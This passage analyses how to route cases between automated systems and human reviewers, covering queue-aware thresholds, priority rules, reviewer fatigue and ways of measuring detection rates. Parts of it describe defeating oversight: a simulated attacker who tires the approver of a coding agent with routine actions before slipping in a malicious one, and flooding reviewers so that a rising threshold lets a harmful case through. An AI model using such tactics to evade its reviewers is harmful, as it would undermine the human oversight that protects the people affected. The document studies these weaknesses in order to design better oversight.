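Wang and Rachev state as a theorem that the risk threshold never falls as the backlog grows. Their proof has a gap, because they argue that choosing the lower-cost of two options preserves convexity, which isn't always true. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller proof for a similar model, in which a language model answers questions and can pass them to experts. Its threshold is the accuracy below which a question goes to an expert, so it falls as the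 queue grows. In both models, though, a busier team receives fewer cases.

Both models generously assume that reviewers are always right, that they neither tire nor rush when the queue is long, and that the planner knows the cost of an hour of delay and of a wrong decision. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the language model's accuracy doesn't change over time.

They do drop the common assumption that the reliability of the system's confidence is known in advance. The system has to estimate it from the experts' answers, which it gets only for the questions it passes on. If it becomes too confident early, it stops passing questions on and gets no more answers to correct the estimate. Their method avoids this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy until enough answers have come back. In a test on medical exam questions, the language model was right only 79% of the time even when all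 20 of its attempts agreed. A rule that treated this agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy had at least 20 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning method. The experts in these tests were answer keys with simulated delays, so the result concerns the routing method and not real doctors. When experts answered every question before the next one arrived, taking the queue into account brought no benefit.

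Both papers build on work from 2024 and earlier. Research on "learning to defer" had mostly assigned a fixed cost to each human decision. Saketos and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Alves and colleagues that gave each expert a workload limit and assigned cases using earlier estimates of each expert's errors. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, also modelled the queue of posts waiting for review. They criticised the usual practice of reviewing posts whose scores fall between two fixed thresholds, because arrivals and reviewer numbers change through the day. Their rule sends a post for review when the expected loss from leaving it to the system outweighs the delay that the review would cause. They estimate this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

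*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) gives each person or AI model a target share of tasks over the long run, such as 10%, and applies a growing penalty to anyone who has received more than their share. This controls the long-run workload but does not model tasks waiting in a queue. A radiologist could meet her target even if she received 30 scans on Monday morning and none until Thursday.

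It is hard to say how much a moving threshold saves in practice. Wang and Rachev report that their optimal policy cut total cost by 55% in a simulation, from 58.37 with a fixed threshold to 26.05. But that fixed threshold was a poor one. Its average queue of 0.22 tasks implies that it sent only about 3% of tasks to reviewers, who could have handled 60%. With the paper's own inputs and the Erlang C formula, a fixed threshold of 0.31 would cost about 24, less than the reported cost of the optimal policy. The paper also gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 tasks a minute can do only six. The simulation is therefore not evidence for the size of the saving. In PixSim, whether the queue-aware rule does better depends on the fixed rule it is compared with. Zeimarani and colleagues also tested a rule with a fixed cut-off and an hourly limit on alerts,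 which never blocks a payment without review. With six analysts, it lost 41% of the money, against 22% for the queue-aware rule. Only the fixed rule that also blocks the riskiest payments outright did better than the queue-aware rule, losing 12%.

A moving threshold also needs an upper limit. Without one, a long enough queue will lead the system to decide very risky cases without human review. Someone who understood the rule could flood the reviewers with harmless cases to get a harmful one through.

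### Drift when reviewers are busy

A routing rule depends on how often the system is wrong at each risk score, and that rate can change. Payments that the system rates as 5% likely to be fraudulent may turn out to be fraudulent 10% of the time after criminals adopt a new method. Wang and Rachev call this reliability drift, and it affects the threshold in two opposite ways.

Drift raises the cost of automated errors at every score, which is a reason to send more cases to people. But if the drift is likely to last, many more cases will also need review tomorrow, which makes each reviewer hour more valuable and is a reason to send fewer. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls during drift only if the first effect is at least as large as the second, which they have to assume. They think this is typical of fraud and healthcare, where a missed case costs far more than a delay. A planner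 can't check the assumption from the inputs alone, because calculating the value of a reviewer hour requires solving the whole model.

The model also assumes that the organisation knows at once when drift begins. In practice, the first sign may be a reviewer who keeps disagreeing with the system, and a long queue may delay her reviews.

Drift therefore increases the need for review when reviewers are busiest. Suppose the invented operation has a separate review team with 18 productive hours a day. The team normally reviews 110 cases a day, which takes 14.7 hours. During drift, 220 cases a day are too risky to automate, and reviewing them takes 29.3 hours. If drift lasts five days in every 25, the average workload is 17.6 hours a day, just within capacity. But the backlog grows by more than 11 hours on each day of drift and reaches 57 hours by the end of the fifth. A new case then waits about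 three working days, and the team needs 17 ordinary days to catch up.

Wang and Rachev prove that a team whose capacity exceeds this long-run average can keep its queue finite without automating unacceptable risks. If capacity is below the average, no routing rule can do both, and the organisation has to add reviewers or accept fewer cases. The example passes their test, but a three-day wait during a wave of fraud is still a poor result, so the planner should simulate the drift and examine the slowest cases during it.

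### Which case goes first

When several cases are waiting, first come, first served is simple but can lead to high delay costs. The c-mu rule scores each case by multiplying the cost of an hour's delay (c) by the rate at which an analyst completes such cases (mu). Analysts take the highest-scoring case first.

Suppose the penalty for an hour's delay is 1 for a human review and 10 for an investigation. An analyst can finish 7.5 eight-minute reviews an hour, so a review scores 1 × 7.5 = 7.5. She can finish half of a two-hour investigation in an hour, so an investigation scores 10 × 0.5 = 5. The review goes first, even though the penalty for delaying the investigation is ten times as large.

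When one review and one investigation are waiting, doing the review first costs less. The investigation then starts eight minutes later, which costs 10 × 8/60 = 1.33. If the investigation goes first, the review waits two hours, which costs 2.

The rule minimises the average cost of delay if that cost grows steadily with time and analysts finish each case before starting another. But it can leave long cases waiting a long time. The waits below are for the analyst in an earlier example, who receives four reviews an hour and one investigation every ten hours, and they count only her working hours. The averages hold for any handling times with a CV of 1, and the percentiles assume exponential handling times.

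| Order | Average wait, reviews | Average wait, investigations | 95th percentile, investigations | Cost of waiting per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours | 8.1 hours | 8.8 |
| Reviews first (c-mu rule) | 1.0 hours | 3.8 hours | 17.8 hours | 7.8 |
| Investigations first | 2.2 hours | 0.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 9.4 |

The c-mu rule costs 11% less than first come, first served, but it more than doubles both the average and the 95th percentile wait for an investigation. The 95th percentile reaches 17.8 hours, or about three days at six productive hours a day. While an investigation waits, new reviews keep arriving and take up 53% of the analyst's time, so the work ahead of it clears at less than half speed.

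Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what an investigation contains. If a thief can empty an account in an afternoon, the first few hours of delay cost far more than later ones, rather than a steady 10 an hour, and by the third day there is nothing left to save. An organisation could keep the c-mu order but move any investigation to the front after it has waited four hours. No simple formula covers that combination, so it is worth simulating. Kovtun, Huralnyk and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive decision-making in security operations center alert escalation under resource constraints*, design a routing rule for security alerts that aims to shorten the longest queues instead of the average one. They tested it on two datasets of network traffic, without real analysts.

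The order is also sensitive to the inputs. If investigations average less than 80 minutes, their score rises above 7.5 and they go first. A team that has timed only 30 investigations, and knows only that the average is between 77 and 163 minutes, can't be sure which order the rule gives.

Sorting mistakes weaken the rule further. The system has to predict which cases are reviews and which are investigations before anyone opens them. If 5% of the cases labelled as reviews are really investigations, cases with that label have an average delay cost of 1.45 and an average handling time of 13.6 minutes, and the label's score falls from 7.5 to 6.4. If 40% of the cases labelled as investigations are really reviews, that label's score rises from 5 to 5.1. Together, these errors shrink the gap between the two scores from 2.5 to 1.3, so there is less to gain from putting one label first.

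A mislabelled investigation goes ahead of the other investigations and then keeps every review behind it waiting for two hours. A mislabelled review waits 3.8 hours on average instead of one. The worst mistake is missing an emergency. If delaying an investigation costs 100 an hour, its score should be 50 and it should go straight to the front. If it is labelled as an ordinary investigation, it waits 3.8 hours on average, at a cost of about 380.

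*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) analyses this problem for very busy systems. It derives a near-optimal priority score from each case's predicted type and illustrates the method with models that detect toxic online comments. It also recommends choosing between prediction models by their effect on the queue. A model with slightly lower overall accuracy could be better if it rarely mistakes a long or urgent case for a routine one.

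## When reviewers speed up, tire or miss more under load

So far, the simulated reviewers have worked at the same average speed and recognised the same share of problems whether two cases were waiting or fifty. Real reviewers can respond to a long queue by reading less of each case, which shortens the queue but makes the oversight worse.

The two-post queue from the Erlang C example, with its 8-minute reviews, shows how this happens. Suppose the two reviewers finish 20% more cases an hour whenever at least one case is waiting, which cuts the time per case to 6.7 minutes. Suppose also that they recognise only 40% of problems when they hurry, compared with 60% at their normal pace. They hurry through about 72% of cases, so they recognise about 46% of problems overall. For the software fault that affects five cases an hour, one in ten of which goes to a person, the results are:

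| | Constant speed | Faster when cases are waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wait | 42 min | 10 min |
| Problems recognised | 60% | 46% |
| Median time-to-alert | 3.1 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 95th percentile of time-to-alert | 10.8 hours | 13.3 hours |

A manager who looked only at waiting times would think the team had improved. A planner can make the same mistake by taking handling times from a busy month's log and the detection rate from an unhurried training exercise. The simulated reviewers would then be both fast and careful, a combination nobody has observed in the real reviewers.

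### How many cases to give one reviewer

In this example, which uses invented figures, a reviewer detects 90% of faults when she handles 40 cases a day, and her detection rate falls by one percentage point for each additional case. The detection index is the number of cases she handles in a day multiplied by her detection rate. Multiplying the index by the share of cases that contain a fault, here always 2%, gives the number of faults she catches in a day.

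| Cases a day | Detection rate | Detection index | Faults caught in 200 days | Faults missed in 200 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 90% | 36 | 144 | 16 |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| 65 | 65% | 42.25 | 169 | 91 |
| 80 | 50% | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 90 | 40% | 36 | 144 | 216 |

She catches no more faults at 90 cases a day than at 40. Each extra case gives her another chance to find a fault but makes her slightly worse at reviewing all the others. The 65th case adds 0.65 to the index but reduces the contribution of the other 64 by 0.64, so it is barely worth sending, and a 66th would lower the index.

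Most routing rules send the riskiest cases first, so the extra cases are usually less risky, which lowers the best load. If the first 40 cases each day have a 2% fault rate and the rest have 1%, the best load is 45 cases a day. At 65 cases a day, the reviewer catches about seven fewer faults over 200 days than at 40. A cap on review time, like the one Naito proposes, could keep the load from exceeding the best level.

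These assumptions also change the estimated value of hiring a second reviewer. If two reviewers share 90 cases, each handles 45 and detects 85% of the faults, so together they catch 306 in 200 days, compared with 144 for one reviewer alone. A simulation with a fixed detection rate would show that the second reviewer shortens the queue but catches no extra faults.

### Making speed depend on load

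An event-by-event program applies the effects of workload and fatigue when a reviewer opens a case. It uses the number of cases waiting and how long she has worked to adjust the handling time drawn when the case arrived, and to set the chance that she recognises a problem. It then compares that chance with a random number drawn in advance to determine whether she does.

Pressure and tiredness need separate terms. A reviewer who hurries because of a long queue can slow down again once it clears, but a tired reviewer needs rest. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, made a similar distinction in a study of a US hospital. They defined load as the number of requests divided by the staff available, and overwork as load above its expected level over a preceding period. A planner could adapt these definitions like this:

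handling time = drawn time × (1 − a × excess load + b × overwork)

Excess load is the fraction by which the current number of cases per reviewer exceeds the normal number, and overwork is the average excess load over the past few hours. With invented values of 0.2 for a and 0.3 for b, a load 50% above normal makes each case 10% quicker at first. If the extra load continues for several hours, each case then takes 5% longer than normal.

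Kc and Terwiesch found that hospital work sped up when load rose but slowed down when high load persisted. Among more than 17,000 patient transports within the hospital, a 20% rise in load shortened the journey by half a minute, or about 3%. In heart and chest surgery, a 10% rise in load shortened patients' stays by about two days. But when load stayed 1% above average for a week, stays lengthened by almost six hours, and a 10% rise in overwork went with a 2% rise in the risk of death. Hospital stays are too different from case reviews for a planner to borrow these numbers, but the reversal is a reason to include both speed-up and fatigue in the simulation.

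There is also a limit to how much staff can speed up. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that as hospitals fill, patients' stays lengthen, shorten and then lengthen again. A simulation that let reviewers speed up without limit would make even a badly understaffed plan look workable. The simulation should draw review times from periods of normal load, because times from busy periods already include some hurrying, which the formula would count twice.

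### A modelled reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines how often a coding agent's actions should go to a person for approval. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand as safe, needing approval or dangerous enough to block, and deliberately included many hard cases, such as disguised commands to delete files. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100 for risk, and a language model scored the rest. An action goes to the reviewer if its score reaches a threshold.

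The three reviewers were a language model told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer. They agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The kappa measures how much these prompts disagree, but it doesn't show how much people would.

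The reviewer's fatigue is entirely assumed. In Turan's simulation, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews she has done and C is the number she can do before tiring. If C is 25, she catches everything in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan combined this curve with the risk scores and labels for the 125 actions:

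| Reviews before tiring (assumed) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first rises with the escalation rate and then falls. Escalating too few actions lets the system approve dangerous ones without review, while escalating too many tires the reviewer before she reaches some of the dangerous ones. Turan presents this as a consequence of the assumed curve and wants a study of real reviewers to replace that curve.

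The result also depends on the order of review. In this model, an extra review can harm only later reviews. If all 125 actions were waiting at once and the reviewer took the highest scores first, the extra low-risk actions would come last. She would still catch at least 20% of the dangerous ones among them, so escalating everything would be the safest choice. An agent normally waits for approval before it continues, so a live queue can't be fully sorted by score, but a team that reviews yesterday's actions in a batch could sort them this way.

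An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. With C at 25, Turan simulated an attacker who takes 50 routine actions before one malicious one. If the system escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer has done 44 reviews by the time the malicious action arrives, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 routine actions. A threshold that rises with the queue would also spare the reviewer some of this work, although, as noted earlier, an attacker could exploit that too.

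### Routing around fatigue

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a routing system called FALCON to account for fatigue. It decides whether a person or an AI model should classify each image, based on the image itself and how many the person has already classified. It learns by trial and error over simulated sessions, with limits on the share of images that go to the person. It can therefore save the person for a hard image later in the session.

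The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp[k × (n − m)])

Here n is the number of images she has classified, m is the point halfway down the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 images, her accuracy starts at 90%, rises to nearly 100% after five images, then falls to 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60.

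Zhang and colleagues cite Newell and Rosenbloom's work on skill acquisition for the warm-up, and a 2015 paper by Steven Estes on subjective mental workload for the decline. Perceived workload is different from error rate, so Estes's paper supports the general shape of the decline better than any particular number. The experiments drew the peak, the lowest level and the steepness at random from chosen ranges. The model also assumes that every image is equally tiring and that people recover overnight but not during a session.

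FALCON scored between 0.9 and 3 percentage points higher than the next-best method on four sets of images, averaged over different divisions of work between person and AI. It also did best when Zhang and colleagues tested it with a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammograms (breast X-rays), in which the rate of correct recalls for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That test was a simulation on images of colon tissue and used the mammogram curve in place of a person, so nobody has yet shown that the method helps a tired reviewer.

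### When longer sessions do no measurable harm

A much larger study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no such decline among 360 experts examining mammograms from more than a million women in England's screening programme. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds for the first woman after a break of at least 20 minutes to 55 seconds for the 200th. Over the same span, the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers detected did not measurably change.

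Case order probably doesn't explain this. In part of the data, two experts read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe an airport study in which baggage screeners who worked 20 minutes found the same share of simulated threats as those who worked up to 60 minutes with optional breaks.

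The evidence is mixed. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, found a 5% relative fall in detected cancers and a 19% fall in false alarms over the first 100 cases. Experts in both countries may have become less willing to recall women as a session went on, and this may have increased missed cancers more in Norway. A planner should therefore not assume that working faster or longer always means missing more. These studies also do not show that reviewers can safely speed up when a manager or a growing queue sets the pace.

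### Approving more and ignoring alerts

Reviewers' behaviour can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

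Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably approving more out of habit, though they say they can't establish the cause. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues treat the fall in comments as evidence of less careful reading, but the agents may have improved, and better code would also need fewer comments. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many faults the code contained.

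Too many alerts can make reviewers abandon a queue. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that checks health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. An automatic system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers stopped using it and inspected the data by hand, guided partly by the news, and missed important events in smaller regions. The researchers replaced the alerts with a ranked list and report that reviewers became 54 times more efficient, although this figure comes from the system's own developers and a very small team of reviewers. A simulation that sends every free reviewer to the next alert would not reproduce this problem, because the real reviewers were busy with other work while the alerts sat unopened.

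*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines alert fatigue by three measures: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the false-alarm rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The survey relies mainly on analysts' own accounts of their work for the fall in accuracy. It also describes analysts who cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts or skimming by severity.

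In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separate two possible causes of alert fatigue in medicine: overload from too much or too complex work, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Extra reviewers reduce overload at once but may do little for someone who has learnt over months that an alert is usually wrong. A simulation of desensitisation would need to track each reviewer's past alerts as well as today's queue.

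Staff under pressure may also skip work that a count of cases doesn't capture. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, studied a hospital's trauma department. In a summary of the research, Savin reports that busier doctors recorded substantially fewer patients as high-severity at discharge, even after allowing for differences between patients. A busy oversight reviewer might similarly make the right decision but leave out the shared incident number.

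### Measuring the curve with planted cases

A team can measure its own detection rate by planting cases with known faults among the ordinary ones. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) used cases with known answers to measure how detection and false-alarm rates changed with load in a laboratory. Volunteers classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, in two-minute rounds of 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. Each person did six rounds at each load, in random order and with rests between rounds. The researchers calculated both rates at the four loads and drew straight lines between those points to estimate the rates at intermediate loads.

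The computer labelled any unfinished objects at random. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model, in which people classify ten objects at their normal accuracy and the rest are labelled at random, came within ten percentage points of the measured rates. At a load of 15, detection in this model falls from 87% to about 75%, even though the person judges as accurately as before. A team should therefore record unopened cases separately from missed faults. The researchers also excluded 10 of the 28 participants because they completed fewer than 55% of the tasks, so the curve leaves out the people who finished least.

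In a live operation, the software can release planted cases at different queue lengths and hours of the shift. Every planted case should come from the same pool, so that a difference between busy and quiet periods doesn't simply reflect harder faults. The software must also stop planted payments or commands from taking effect. The number of faults needed for a margin of error of m is about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

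where p is the detection rate. A margin of ten percentage points takes 35 planted faults at a rate of 90%, 88 at 65%, and 93 at 40%. Measuring all three loads in the invented example therefore takes 216 faults. At eight minutes each, reviewing them takes 29 hours. If staff also need 20 minutes to prepare each one, preparation takes 72 hours, so most of the cost never appears in the reviewers' queue.

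With five planted faults a day, the test would take about 43 working days and 2.3 hours of staff time a day. This extra work would raise the invented operation's utilisation from 89% to 92% and its chance of an overrun from 26% to about 33%, unless staff prepared the cases on quiet days. Loads well above normal are better tested in practice sessions, because a reviewer rushing through 90 real claims in a day may make mistakes that hurt claimants.

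Planted faults can make the detection rate look too high. If 2% of the operation's 110 daily reviews contain a real fault, reviewers see about two a day, and planting five more each day more than triples that number. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss a model in which people search less thoroughly when targets are rare, so the extra faults may make reviewers more careful than usual. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Planting fewer faults reduces the effect on reviewers' care, but the test then takes longer.

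### Blind second reviews

A blind second review tests reviewers on real cases. A colleague decides the case without seeing the first decision, and a third person settles any disagreement. In England's breast screening programme, two experts examine each woman's mammograms separately and disagreements usually go to arbitration, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*.

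An oversight team that repeats one human review in ten does 11 second reviews a day, which take 88 minutes before any arbitration. At a 2% fault rate, those reviews include a real fault only about once every four and a half days. Collecting 88 real faults this way would take 400 working days and 587 hours of second reviews, while preparing and reviewing 88 planted faults would take about 41 hours.

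The second reviewer will miss some faults too, but the team can still estimate the first reviewer's detection rate from the faults that the second one finds. If second reviewers find 20 faults and the first reviewers had caught 13 of them, the estimate is 65%, plus or minus about 21 percentage points. This works only if the two reviewers miss faults independently. If both overlook the same difficult ones, the estimate will be too high. Second reviewers should also work at a normal pace, because a rushed second check is a poor standard for judging a rushed first one.

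Logs can provide a warning sign that takes less effort to collect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora (2026)* tracked three people who labelled texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches where long runs increased. In oversight, long runs can be normal. If a reviewer rightly approves 95% of cases, her average run of approvals is 20, so a run of 30 is weak evidence of a problem. A sudden change in her usual pattern is a reason to plant more test cases.

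The planner can then put the measured detection rates into the simulation and interpolate linearly between the tested loads. If the team has tested 40, 65 and 90 cases a day, the results are not a reliable guide to detection rates at 120. If a staffing plan regularly pushes reviewers beyond the highest tested load, the team needs to run another test at the higher load before relying on the predicted time-to-alert.
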